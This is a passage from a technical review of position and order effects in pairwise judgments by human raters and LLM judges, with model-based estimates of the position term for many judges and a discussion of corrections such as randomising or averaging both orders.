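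Real LLM judges fall in between. *MEDit-Bench* found that repeated runs in the same order were highly consistent, even though swapping the order had a large effect. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* reports that GPT-4o-mini changed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at temperature 1, which leaves some randomness in the output. But when the paper used a judge's own probabilities, the chance of choosing a given answer was between 20% and 80% for 43% of pairs, so storing only one verdict per order leaves out a good deal of uncertainty.

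If a judge reports probabilities, the problem largely disappears, because the two log-odds for a pair give β directly, without counting verdicts or assuming that they are independent. If only verdicts are available, asking the same question several times adds much less information than the same number of independent answers would. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, judgments of the same prompt shared part of their noise. Nominal 95% confidence intervals that treated every judgment as independent covered the true value only 83 to 84% of the time, even though the model included all the biases.

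### Why length is harder than position

Many LLM judges also favor longer answers, and it is tempting to add a term for length in the same way. If ℓ_i is the length of item i and k is the judge's preference for length, the log-odds that item i, shown first, beats item j are

s_i − s_j + k(ℓ_i − ℓ_j) + β.

If ℓ_i is the length of item i and k is the coefficient on the length difference, adding δℓ_i to every item's score and subtracting δ from k leaves the predicted choices unchanged for any δ. An item has the same length in every comparison, so the item scores can absorb any effect of length. Position differs from length because the same item can come first in one comparison and second in another. In the baseline design, however, the baseline always comes first, so its score can absorb the effect of position too.

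*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested how well k can be estimated from real comparisons. It varied k over a range of two units, refitted all the scores at each value and recorded the change in the best log-likelihood. The change was 0.0000 nats (units of natural log-likelihood) in all 48 pools of items, and a 26-fold increase in comparisons made no difference. The position term was identifiable in the same data because the judges had seen every pair in both orders.

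A Bayesian fit still produces a value for k, but the prior determines it. The usual prior in effect assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, so the fit treats any tendency of longer answers to win as bias. In the paper's simulations, this improved the selection of the best items when the assumption was roughly true, but made it worse once the correlation between quality and length passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up.

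As a remedy, the researchers wrote a terse and a wordy version of each answer and gave both the same quality score. When a judge compares the two versions, quality cancels and the log-odds depend only on k and β. With this design, the evidence about k grew from 10.8 nats with 8 answers to 172.7 nats with 40. The design relies on the extra words adding nothing of value, so the researchers used elaboration that added no content.

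A judge's preference for answers from its own model family can also be impossible to separate from quality. Liu and colleagues prove that if all the models and judges come from two families, changes in the family terms can exactly offset changes in the scores. In their example, with one model and one judge per family, every comparison splits evenly whether the two models are equally good or their scores differ by a full unit. Adding a judge from a third family, with none of its own models being evaluated, makes the separation possible if that judge compares models from both of the original families.

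### A constant effect or one that varies with the gap

So far β has been the same for every pair. If the order effect depends on the size of the gap x, the odds of "always first" to "always second" are e^(2β(x)), where β(x) is the even part of the log-odds. An analyst can therefore group swapped pairs by gap size and estimate β separately in each group. The table shows the results this would give for the shifted complementary log-log link.

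| Gap | Always first, per 1,000 pairs | Always second, per 1,000 pairs | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 1 | 191 | 118 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 89 | 5 | 1.40 |

Percentages of changed verdicts cannot replace this calculation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Shi and colleagues that position bias is most pronounced when the quality gap is small. A constant β would produce the same pattern. When the order is swapped, the judge with β = 1.10 changes its choice of answer in 62.5% of equal pairs but only 5.8% of pairs with a gap of 4. The finding is compatible with a β that stays constant, falls or even rises slowly as the gap grows.

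The ordinary habit of giving ties to the first-shown answer can make the position term β rise with the quality gap. Suppose a judge follows Davidson's tie model with ν = 2 but must choose a winner, and resolves every tie this way. Then β is 1.10 for equal items, 1.21 at a gap of 2 and 1.50 at a gap of 4. Zhang and colleagues prove that one cannot infer from forced choices alone how often a judge would have called a tie, so allowing ties is the easier way to detect this habit.

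The gaps used to sort pairs into groups should come from other data, such as a different set of verdicts or items of known quality. Otherwise, the same chance variation in the verdicts can affect both a pair's group and the estimate for that group. Estimates for unequal pairs also require large samples. At a gap of 2, the judge in the last table picks the second slot twice in only about 5 of 1,000 pairs, so a sample of 100 such pairs would often contain none and could not distinguish a β of 1.4 from a much larger one.

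## Order effects in human raters

In many comparison tasks, people favour either the first or the second item, depending on the task. Tasters mostly prefer the first, people judging weights or sounds mostly pick the second, and voters in one large set of chatbot comparisons showed no preference for either. Part of the difference may come from how the items are presented. A judge who gets them one after the other has to compare the second with a memory of the first, while a judge who sees both on a screen can look back.

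In a balanced design, the share of choices that go to the first item converts directly to β only if the items are equally good. Otherwise the conversion gives a value too close to zero, because raters choose a clearly better item in either position. The values of β below are converted from each source's percentages unless the source reports fitting the model itself.

### Tasting one item after the other

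*Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993) analysed the largest taste test discussed here, a commercial study of 8,000 chewing-gum users in ten American shopping malls. Each person chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank a glass of water, waited six minutes and chewed a second. They then answered 16 questions comparing the two, such as which was better, sweeter or softer. The study balanced the serving order, so without an order effect the first gum would have received half the choices on every question.

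| Question | Chose the first gum | β |
|---|---|---|
| Better aroma | 64.1% | 0.58 |
| Liked better overall | 60.8% | 0.44 |
| Stronger flavour | 55.8% | 0.23 |
| Sweeter | 53.8% | 0.15 |
| Sticks more to teeth | 44.5% | −0.22 |

Sampling error is small. The 95% interval for overall liking runs from about 0.39 to 0.48. The differences between questions are therefore real, even though the same people were judging the same gums. Sticking to teeth is a fault, so the negative value in the last row probably reflects the same general preference for the first gum. (Almost half the tasters had no preference on that question, and the percentage leaves them out.)

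A wine-tasting study found a similar result in a much smaller sample. In *Order in Choice*, Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues (2009) told 142 people in Ontario that they would taste different wines of one grape variety, then poured each person the same wine two to five times. Because the wines were identical, any preference had to come from order. The reported test statistic implies that, of the 32 people who tasted two samples, 22 preferred the first and 10 the second. D is therefore 0.38 and β is 0.79 (95% interval 0.04 to 1.54).

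In the longer sequences the last wine also did well, especially among people who knew about wine. Mantonakis and colleagues explain both effects with one process: the taster keeps a current favourite, and each new wine has a 30% chance of replacing it. With five identical wines, this gives the first a 24% chance of being chosen, the next three 10%, 15% and 21%, and the last 30%. The last wine does best because it has to win only one comparison, even though every comparison favours the earlier wine. To fit the data closely, however, the researchers had to let the favourite's advantage grow from 70–30 to 80–20 over the sequence.

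People favoured the first item in only some older taste tests. Hunt's review of these tests cites six of cakes and breakfast cereal in which two-thirds of people chose the first product (β = 0.69), and 15 of experimental foods with no order effect. The broadest evidence comes from Penny and two colleagues, whose 1972 review covers 463 product tests. They counted a test as favouring a slot if that slot led by at least two percentage points.

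| Type of product | First favoured | No difference | Second favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 60 | 72 | 115 |
| Household products and toiletries | 85 | 81 | 50 |

The review gives no sample sizes, and in small tests chance alone would often produce a two-point lead. But those leads would go to each slot about equally often, and neither row is close to an even split. Food leaned toward the second item and the other products toward the first, so it isn't safe to assume that people prefer the first thing they taste.

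In 1956 Mitchell had people compare two whiskeys and found that they tended to prefer the first. The preference disappeared among people who had drunk a different whiskey beforehand. The advantage may therefore belong to the first taste of the session rather than the first item of each pair. If so, a taster who judges many pairs in a row might show it only on the first pair.

### Weights and sounds

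Psychologists have studied order in successive judgments since the nineteenth century. They use the term "time-order error" for a tendency to judge the first or the second stimulus as greater. One such experiment supplied the data for the early order-effect models. R Documentation's *Weights Judging Data* describes how Beaver and Gokhale asked 50 people in 1975 which of two bottles of lead shot felt heavier. The bottles weighed from 90 to 110 grams, and everyone judged all 20 ordered pairs. When the 90-gram and 100-gram bottles were compared, 44 people correctly chose the 100-gram bottle if it came second, but only 36 did if it came first.

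The University of Tübingen publishes a fit of Davidson and Beaver's model to these data. Its order parameter is 1.337 in favour of the second bottle, which converts to β = −0.29 (95% interval −0.45 to −0.11). Someone lifting two equally heavy bottles would call the second one heavier 57% of the time.

Wickelmaier (2009), in *Multi-Attribute Probabilistic Choice Models*, reports a similar value from an experiment in which 39 selected listeners compared recorded music in eight audio formats, such as mono, stereo and five-channel surround, with the order counterbalanced. When listeners judged which sound was more enveloping, β was −0.30, an advantage for the second sound. The second sound also had the advantage on six of the other eight attributes, including overall preference. Listeners more often picked the first sound as more distant, and order made no difference to judgments of brightness.

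These two experiments also show how far a raw slot rate can understate β.

| Task | Judgments | First item chosen | β from that rate | β from a fit with item scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier bottle | 1,000 | 46% | −0.16 | −0.29 |
| More enveloping sound | 1,092 | 45% | −0.20 | −0.30 |

Many of the pairs were easy, which pulled the overall rates toward 50%. The gum figures in the previous section are probably too small for the same reason, but less so if most of the gums were similar.

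When people compare the lengths of short tones, the direction of the order effect can change. Hunt cites one study in which people tended to judge the first of two tones as longer, and another in which they tended to choose the second. In the second study, the preference reversed when the researchers lengthened the pause between the tones, and it disappeared when they told people whether their answers were correct.

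### A shifted curve or a different slope

The psychologists Rolf Ulrich and Dirk Vorberg distinguish two kinds of order effect in experiments of this type: a shift in the point at which two stimuli seem equal, and a difference in sensitivity between the two orders. The distinction is easiest to see when one stimulus, the standard, stays fixed and the other, the comparison, varies. For each order, the experimenter plots how often people judge the comparison to be greater.

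A constant β implies a shift, which moves the two curves apart but leaves them equally steep. If the comparison exceeds the standard by x, the log-odds of choosing the comparison are γx + β when it comes first and γx − β when it comes second. The curves reach 50% at x = −β/γ and x = β/γ, respectively.

Unequal slot weights produce a difference in sensitivity, with one curve steeper than the other, because the slope for the comparison is the weight of the slot it occupies. If the weights are 0.8 for the first slot and 1.2 for the second, and the standard is at zero, people choose a comparison one unit above the standard 69% of the time when it is in the first slot and 77% when it is in the second. For a comparison one unit below the standard, the figures are 31% and 23%. Averaged over the two orders, people choose the first stimulus in 46% of trials with the stronger comparison and 54% of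 trials with the weaker one, so they show no overall preference for either slot if there are equal numbers of both.

The weights data show no sign of this second kind of effect. The constant-β model fits very well, with a deviance of 6.6 on 15 degrees of freedom, so adding terms could reduce the deviance by at most 6.6. However, the bottles differed by at most 20 grams, which is too narrow a range to reveal a small difference in slopes.

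The same model fits the judgments of envelopment poorly, but order doesn't seem to be the main reason. Wickelmaier improved the fit by allowing for listeners treating formats with no distinct sounds behind the listener as a group, and β barely changed. One pair, stereo and a surround format, is still an outlier. None of the 19 listeners who heard stereo first chose it, whereas 9 of the 20 who heard it second did. The improved model predicts about 4 and 7, respectively. With 28 pairs in the experiment, one outlier of this size is only weak evidence that the order effect varies between pairs.

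### Side by side on a screen

Crowdsourced comparisons usually show both items at once, so memory matters less, but inattention may matter more. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, built a model for workers who are sometimes careless. On each task, a worker answers from quality with probability q and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features, such as which item is on the left. If position is the only such feature and L is the chance that a careless answer goes to the first item, the first item wins with probability

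qσ(x) + (1 − q)L.

This differs from adding β to the log-odds. With q = 0.8 and L = 1, one answer in five goes to the first item without any comparison, so that item wins at least 20% of the time, however bad it is. The even part of the log-odds, which acts as the position term, is 0.41 for equal items and rises to 0.69 at a gap of 2 and 1.46 at a gap of 4.

On real crowdsourced data, this approach ranked items more accurately than earlier models. Bugakova and colleagues argue that it also wastes less information than discarding every worker who shows a position bias, since such workers may be biased only when tired or confused. The gain in accuracy doesn't measure position bias alone, because the model can also account for workers' reactions to other features, such as a page's background design.

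Position can affect choices even when people see all the items at once in random order. In *The Hubble Image Similarity Project* (2025), reviewers looked at a page of astronomical images and selected those most like a reference image. They chose images near the start of each row significantly more often than expected by chance, although the effect on the final similarity measurements was small. Some reviewers may have stopped before searching the whole page, which is less likely when there are only two images to compare.

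### People comparing AI outputs

It is hard to find figures on how often people comparing AI outputs choose the one in each position. Researchers routinely randomise the order to remove its effect, but they tend not to measure that effect.

*Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) gives the clearest figure, based on 27,734 comparisons of chatbot responses. With positions randomised, people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. The sampling error for that many votes is about 0.6 percentage points, so the rate implies a β within about 0.02 of zero. The paper's three AI judges all favoured the second response.

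Other recent studies allow no such estimate:

- *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgments about persuasion, plots how often its human annotators chose each slot. But the correct answer was in the second slot in most of the cases they saw, so their choices partly reflect accuracy.
- *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) had 100 annotators compare AI answers with real users' answers side by side, and randomised the order to reduce position bias.
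- *LLMAdBench* (2026) randomised the order of chatbot responses containing advertisements. Its preference estimates were almost the same in random halves of the data, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975. This does not rule out an order effect, because both halves would contain it.

Researchers have long tended to leave presentation order out of their data. For example, Agresti's table of cola preferences from 53 students lists every answer but not which drink each student tasted first.

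Two public voting systems use or record position. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard on which people choose between a left and a right chatbot response. Its Bradley–Terry fit includes a fixed intercept that serves as a position term for the left slot. A separate term marks the model the user was already talking to, which keeps loyalty to that model out of the position term. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), Chi, Chen and colleagues collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users of a tool that offers programmers two pieces of code to insert and logs which model was on top. They randomised the order and fitted a model without an intercept, but their data already code the top model as +1 and the bottom model as −1, so adding an intercept would give β.

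In Copilot Arena, the bottom suggestion also takes more effort to accept, because users press shift and tab together for it and only tab for the top one. Chi and colleagues note that the median vote took seven seconds, which suggests that people did look at both. As a precaution, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only the votes for the second suggestion, because some users may accept the first without really reading the other.

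Whether this filter is harmless depends on what causes the order effect. If careless users always take the first suggestion and everyone else compares fairly, every vote for the second suggestion comes from a fair comparison, and a Bradley–Terry fit to those votes gives the correct gaps. But if all users read both suggestions and have a constant preference of β = 1 for the first, a true gap of 1 appears as 1.43. The gap is inflated because a suggestion must overcome the disadvantage of being second to enter the filtered data, and better suggestions do so more often.

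There is also little evidence on order effects when people read AI outputs one after the other. In a study by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read a debate between two AI models about who committed a crime in a detective story, and had to read its six turns in sequence. The study tested whether rhetorical tricks, such as needless jargon, sway readers. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them.

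The design is poorly suited to measuring an order effect, because there were only four stories and the same side spoke first in every version of a story. If readers agreed more often with the first speaker, the cause could be the order or a more convincing case. The second speaker also spoke last, so the design could not separate an advantage of speaking first from a disadvantage of speaking last. Showing each story in both orders would separate the effect of order from the strength of each side's case, but it would not resolve this second ambiguity.

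### How constant is β in people?

A constant β and occasional carelessness make different predictions about easy pairs. The table shows how often people would choose the first item in a balanced design.

| Gap | Constant β = 0.41 | One answer in five goes to the first item unread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 54% | 60% |
| 4 | 51% | 60% |

Taste tests look more like the middle column. Mitchell tested four pairs of whiskeys, from identical to very different. Tasters strongly preferred the first whiskey when the two were identical and showed no significant preference when they differed most. In Hunt's data, 63.4% of people preferred the first gum when the gums were unwrapped and 58.2% when they could see the brand. Hunt had predicted a smaller effect with brands because they make the products easier to tell apart. Both figures could come from the same β. If the unwrapped gums seemed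 equally good, β would be 0.55, and the same β would give the branded figure if each person felt a gap of about 1.5 in favour of one brand or the other. Brands might also have reduced β, and the percentages aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A constant β is a reasonable model for one question asked under one procedure, and the data from comparisons of lifted weights support it well. But the same value does not hold across questions or procedures. The same gum chewers had a β of 0.58 for aroma and 0.15 for sweetness, and a longer pause between tones reversed the sign of β.

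All these estimates also average over people. If half the voters on a leaderboard had β = 1 and the other half had β = −1, the overall slot rate would be 50%, but a symmetric fit would still shrink small gaps to 79% of their true size. The even split in the chatbot votes does not rule this out. Checking it requires many votes per person, which public voting rarely provides. About 60% of the participants in Scale AI's leaderboard took part in three comparisons or fewer.

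## Position effects in LLM judges

Zheng and colleagues (2023) documented position bias in LLM judges in the paper that introduced MT-Bench. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, showed that swapping the order of two responses can change a judge's verdict. Studies from 2026 report β for more than thirty LLM judges. The values range from −4.7 to 3.5, a far wider range than the −0.3 to 0.8 (approximately) found in the human experiments in the previous section.

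### Fifteen judges on factual answers

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* covers the widest set of commercial judges. The researchers built answers to factual questions from true and false statements, so they knew how good each answer was. Each pool contained 30 answers, exactly five of them entirely true. The judges compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons per pool. The last column of the table gives the share of the five true answers that a symmetric fit placed in its top five.

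| Judge | Pools | β | Picks the first of two equal answers | True answers in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | 1.74 | 85% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1.42 | 81% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1.36 | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1.18 | 76% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | 1.08 | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 0.95 | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 0.35 | 59% | 50% |
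| Phi-4 | 10 | 0.32 | 58% | 86% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 0.05 | 51% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2 | 0.01 | 50% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | −0.08 | 48% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | −0.31 | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | −0.84 | 30% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | −1.30 | 21% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | −2.40 | 8% | 80% |

A judge can rank answers very well and still have a large order effect. Four of the seven judges that found all five true answers have a β of about 1 or more. Every pair appeared in both orders, which protects the ranking, and a strong judge detects a false statement in either position. The order effect appears when two answers are close in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 would pick the first of two equally good answers 80% of the time, although that estimate comes from a single pool.

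The paper lists these seven among its "near-neutral" judges, a label that refers to their weak preference for wordy answers, not to position. The average absolute value of β is 0.76 for these seven and 1.01 for the other eight judges, so the better judges in this set had only slightly smaller order effects.

The developer is also a poor predictor of a model's position effect. The four DeepSeek models span the table's full range, from 1.74 to −2.40. GPT-4o-mini favours the second slot, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 favour the first. Both Gemini models favour the second slot, the smaller one much more strongly.

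The signs in the table are more reliable than the sizes, because the paper gives no confidence intervals for the position terms and the scale of β is partly arbitrary for the best judges. If a judge's verdicts always agree with one fixed ranking plus a fixed bonus for one slot, each doubling of all the scores and β together fits the verdicts better. Only the prior, which favours small values, keeps the estimates from growing without limit. The ratio of β to the gaps between scores is then still meaningful, but a difference between a β of 1.4 and one of 0.9 may not be.

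### How much quality a slot is worth

That ratio is available for the 18 judges in the In-House data, which Liu and colleagues reanalysed. Fifteen of the 18 favour the first slot. β runs from about 3.5 for GLM-4.5-Air to −1.8 for Llama-4-Scout, and is within about 0.6 of zero for half the judges. Only the two largest values, for GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, depend on a statistical correction.

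A judge with sensitivity γ is evenly split when the answer in the less favoured slot is better by |β|/γ. Liu and colleagues scaled the scores so that one unit is one standard deviation of quality among the 45 models compared. The last column below is therefore the lead, in standard deviations, that a model needs to offset being in the less favoured slot.

| Judge | β | Sensitivity | Lead needed |
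|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 2.13 | 0.61 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.03 | 0.42 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.53 | 1.07 | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| cogito-v2 (109B) | −0.86 | 0.41 | 2.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | −1.78 | 0.67 | 2.6 |

β alone would rank these judges misleadingly. Qwen2.5-7B has a β only 0.2 above that of Qwen3-235B, but needs a lead more than six times as large, because it responds so weakly to quality. Gemma-3n-E4B and Qwen2.5-7B are similar on this measure even though one β is nearly three times the other.

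The leads are probably too large when applied to two particular answers. The sensitivities describe how a judge responds to a model's average score, but the weaker model may well have written the better answer to a given prompt. A careful judge then picks the weaker model's answer, which makes the judge look less sensitive than it is.

In this dataset, unlike the previous one, the judges most sensitive to quality have small position terms. All seven with a sensitivity above 0.75 have a β between 0.2 and 0.6. These sensitivities come from fits that include position, so attenuation does not explain the pattern. The two studies may differ because the factual answers contained plain errors. A strong judge's verdicts on them would be nearly certain, which increases the size of β and every other term on the log-odds scale.

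Similar models can have very different position terms here too. Llama-4-Scout has a β of −1.78, while Llama-4-Maverick, from the same release, has a β of 0.31. Two 70-billion-parameter judges from the Llama line, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, have values of 1.03 and about 3.4. Kimi K2 has a β of 0.25 with or without extended reasoning. One pair of models isn't much evidence, but it gives no sign that longer reasoning removes the effect.

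Raw slot rates understate the position preference of LLM judges, as they do for human raters. For Qwen3-235B, the share of choices for the first slot minus the share for the second is 0.13 over all its judgments, while D is 0.26. The figures for Kimi K2 Thinking are 0.08 and 0.12. For Llama-4-Scout, they are 0.63 and 0.71 in favour of the second slot.

### Three judges on summaries

Zhang and colleagues tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings. They showed each judge every pair in both orders. All three judges also appear in the study of factual answers, so the results can be compared. The position terms for summaries below are twice the published values, which puts them on the same scale as β.

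| Judge | β, factual answers | β, summaries | Second slot both times | First slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.84 | −1.14 | 273 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.08 | −0.22 | 68 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | −4.70 | 794 | 1 |

Applying the swapped-pair formula to the counts gives a β of −1.16 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.29 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, close to the values from the full model. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it gives −3.3, with a 95% interval from about −5.2 to −2.5. The interval is wide because the estimate depends on a single pair in which the judge chose the first slot twice, but the whole interval is negative, so the direction of the effect is clear.

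Zhang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V4-Flash as effectively unaffected by position because the credible interval for its position term includes zero. However, the counts, split 68 to 38, suggest a small preference for the second slot. If the judge had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 200 studies. Some pairs may share a source text, which would make this evidence weaker. Gondara and colleagues also found that this judge favored the second slot on a different task.

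Order can decide individual verdicts even when β is near zero. When the two summaries swapped places, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same slot again, and therefore the other summary, in 106 of the 1,000 pairs. In another 36, its verdict changed in some other way, presumably between a win and a tie. The changes went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in β.

### Two estimates for Claude Haiku 4.5

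The two studies agree reasonably well on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For Claude Haiku 4.5, one study implies that the judge picks the first of two equal answers 51% of the time, while the other implies about 1%. The studies differ in several ways that could have caused this gap, but most of those differences don't explain it.

The parameterisation does not explain the disagreement between the two studies. A positive value favours the first slot in both, and converting the second estimate to the scale of β doubles it, which widens the disagreement. The preference for the second slot is also very strong in the raw counts, at 794 pairs against 1.

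Ties do not explain it either. Zhang and colleagues let the judges answer "C" for a tie, whereas the factual-answer study recorded only which answer won. Under Davidson's tie model, allowing ties does not change the odds of a win against a loss. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had used ties to avoid close calls, it would have chosen the same slot twice in fewer pairs than the 794 in which it did.

Both studies also left the judge no room to reason in writing. Zhang and colleagues told the judges to output a single letter, and the other study allowed at most 16 tokens. Both recorded the judge's most probable verdict instead of a random draw. The factual answers also allowed close comparisons, since each pool had five entirely true answers and therefore at least ten pairs of equal quality. A judge with a β of −4.7 would have chosen the second answer in nearly all of these pairs.

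That leaves the texts and the wording of the instructions. A judge can look for a false statement, while choosing between two acceptable summaries is more a matter of taste. The summaries also came with a source text, which made the prompt longer.

The near-zero estimate could also be an average of opposite effects, which would happen if the judge gave the two slots unequal weights. The pools ranged from entirely true answers to very poor ones, so such effects could have cancelled out, but the paper reports only the single term.

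*DIAL* provides a third, less precise measurement. It collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, 18 open-weight and three commercial, on three sets of chatbot and language-model responses. All the judges saw the same pairs in both orders, so the comparison between judges is fair. Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the five judges whose verdicts changed most often when the order was swapped on Chatbot Arena, the largest of the three sets. The other four were Mistral-Small 3.2, Qwen3-30B without reasoning, GLM4-9B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B.

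*DIAL* plots its 21 position terms instead of listing them. They differ substantially in size and sign, and judges with larger terms generally changed their verdicts more often. The fits leave out ties, which made up 0.2% to 25% of verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. The paper acknowledges that leaving out ties hides part of a judge's order effect if the judge calls more ties in one order than in the other.

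Claude Haiku 4.5 was strongly order-sensitive on summaries and chatbot responses, but apparently not on short factual answers. This is most likely because its position term depends on the task. Confirming this would require running both prompts on both sets of texts, to separate the effect of the instructions from that of the material.

DeepSeek-chat shows a similar disagreement, with a β of −2.40 on factual answers and −0.12 in the In-House data. A possible simpler explanation here is that the two studies tested different models. DeepSeek-chat is the name of a service, and DeepSeek has replaced the model behind it more than once.

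The most capable judges measured so far, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, are older than the models that the leading developers released in autumn 2026. There seem to be no published values of the position term β for those newer models, and β differs so much between related models that the older values are a poor basis for guessing the new ones.

### Is β constant across pairs?

Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging the Judges* that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. The dependence on difficulty is compatible with a constant β, but how quickly changed verdicts become rare as comparisons get easier depends on the size of β. The table shows how often swapping the order would change the winner for three constant values of β, assuming the judge doesn't call ties.

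| Gap, in log-odds | β = 0.5 | β = 1.36 (Claude Opus 4.8) | β = −4.70 (Claude Haiku 4.5 on summaries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 67% | 98% |
| 2 | 23% | 36% | 94% |
| 4 | 4% | 7% | 67% |
| 6 | 1% | 1% | 21% |

All three judges follow the same model, but changed verdicts would decline steeply as the gap grows for the first two and, up to a gap of 2, hardly at all for the third. A researcher who tracked changed verdicts might therefore wrongly conclude that the third judge has a different kind of bias.

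The SummEval counts provide a more direct test, which Zhang and colleagues do not point out. They ran the judges at temperature 0, where a model gives its most probable answer, so chance has almost no effect on the verdicts. As explained earlier, a nearly deterministic judge with a constant β never picks the first slot twice on some pairs and the second slot twice on others.

GPT-4o-mini picked the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on 27. Commercial models can give slightly different outputs from run to run even at temperature 0, which might explain a few of the 27 pairs but probably not all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's split is 68 to 38, so its small β is an average of effects in opposite directions. Only Claude Haiku 4.5, with a split of 794 to 1, seems to favor the same slot on nearly every pair.

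A Bradley–Terry model with one β can still describe these verdicts in total, because it treats variation between pairs as random error. For example, if GPT-4o-mini had a β of −1.16 and every pair had a gap of about 2.1, the model would predict 270 pairs with the second slot chosen twice and 27 with the first slot chosen twice. This almost exactly matches the observed result, but the match isn't evidence for the model, because two adjustable numbers can always match two counts. The counts do show that β is an average over pairs, so subtracting it from each pair's log-odds will correct some pairs too much and others in the wrong direction.

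This kind of variation may do little harm to rankings. *DIAL* simulated judges whose position effect differed from pair to pair and fitted a single β to each judge. As the standard deviation of the effect within a judge rose from 0 to 1, the typical error in the fitted β rose from 0.04 to 0.11, and the rank correlation between the estimated and true human preferences fell from about 0.98 to 0.93. Fits that ignored order did worse throughout. But the simulation drew the variation at random, independently of the quality gap. If the order effect grows or shrinks with the gap, the errors no longer average out across pairs and can distort the distances between scores.

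We do not yet know whether real judges behave that way. The earlier findings by Gondara and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues suggest that the content of the answers matters, but neither study measured how β changes as one answer becomes better than the other.

The data for such a measurement already exist. Eight people rated the SummEval summaries, so an analyst could sort the pairs by the size of the human preference and compute β separately for the close and the lopsided ones. If GPT-4o-mini's 300 pairs fell evenly into three groups with the same 10-to-1 split, the 95% interval for β in each group would be about ±0.35, narrow enough to reveal a change of about half a unit but not a smaller one.

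The *DIAL* judgments are better suited to the purpose. They include about 7,000 swapped pairs per judge from Chatbot Arena alone, and the researchers have released the data. Verdicts from the other 20 judges could provide an estimate of the gap that is independent of the judge under test. With that many pairs, even lopsided comparisons should yield enough changed verdicts to show whether β stays constant as the gap grows.

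## Corrections and what each one removes

The position term β differs so much between judges and tasks that researchers cannot reuse a value from earlier work and have to address the order effect in their own data. Corrections range from tossing a coin to set the order of each comparison to fitting a statistical model of a whole panel of judges, and most leave part of the problem unsolved.

### Randomising the order

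Choosing the display order at random requires no extra judgments. If every item has the same chance of coming first, the order effect favours no item on average, but the judge is as biased as before, because randomisation only changes which item benefits from the bias. *Searching for Sound-Meaning Collisions* (2026), an entry in a contest for translating puns, found that the order of the candidates still influenced its LLM judges after randomisation.

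The attenuation therefore remains, and so does some imbalance due to chance. In 100 comparisons of one pair, a coin toss will usually put a given item first between 40 and 60 times. With β = 1, coming first 60 times raises that item's fitted lead by about 0.2. Alternating the orders avoids this imbalance without requiring more comparisons.

Randomising also makes the scores less dependent on how the analyst models position. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* uses one β for all the features on which its judge compares items. Refitting with a separate β for each feature left the scores almost unchanged.

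### Judging both orders and averaging

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the chance imbalance too. Two equally good answers then get the same average result, whatever the value of β. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* when they asked LLMs to compare political texts, such as which of two campaign advertisements was more negative. They averaged the probabilities that the model gave to each choice in the two orders.

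Averaging the two orders requires twice as many judgments. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) measured the benefit for eight typed decision models, which return a probability with each verdict. On 439 pairs, averaging changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 percentage points. All eight had a position bias, whereas none of the 2026 LLM judges in the same study did. But the tests were fairly simple, and even a judge with a large β can look unbiased when one answer is clearly better.

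Averaging judgments over both orders does not remove the attenuation in estimated sensitivity. Liu and colleagues fitted a model without a position term to order-averaged judgments from the In-House data, then divided each judge's sensitivity by the estimate from a model that included position. The median ratio across 15 judges was 93%, but it was only 71% for gemma-3n-E4B and 54% for Llama-4-Scout. A ranking method that weights judges by their sensitivity would therefore give Llama-4-Scout about half the weight it should have.

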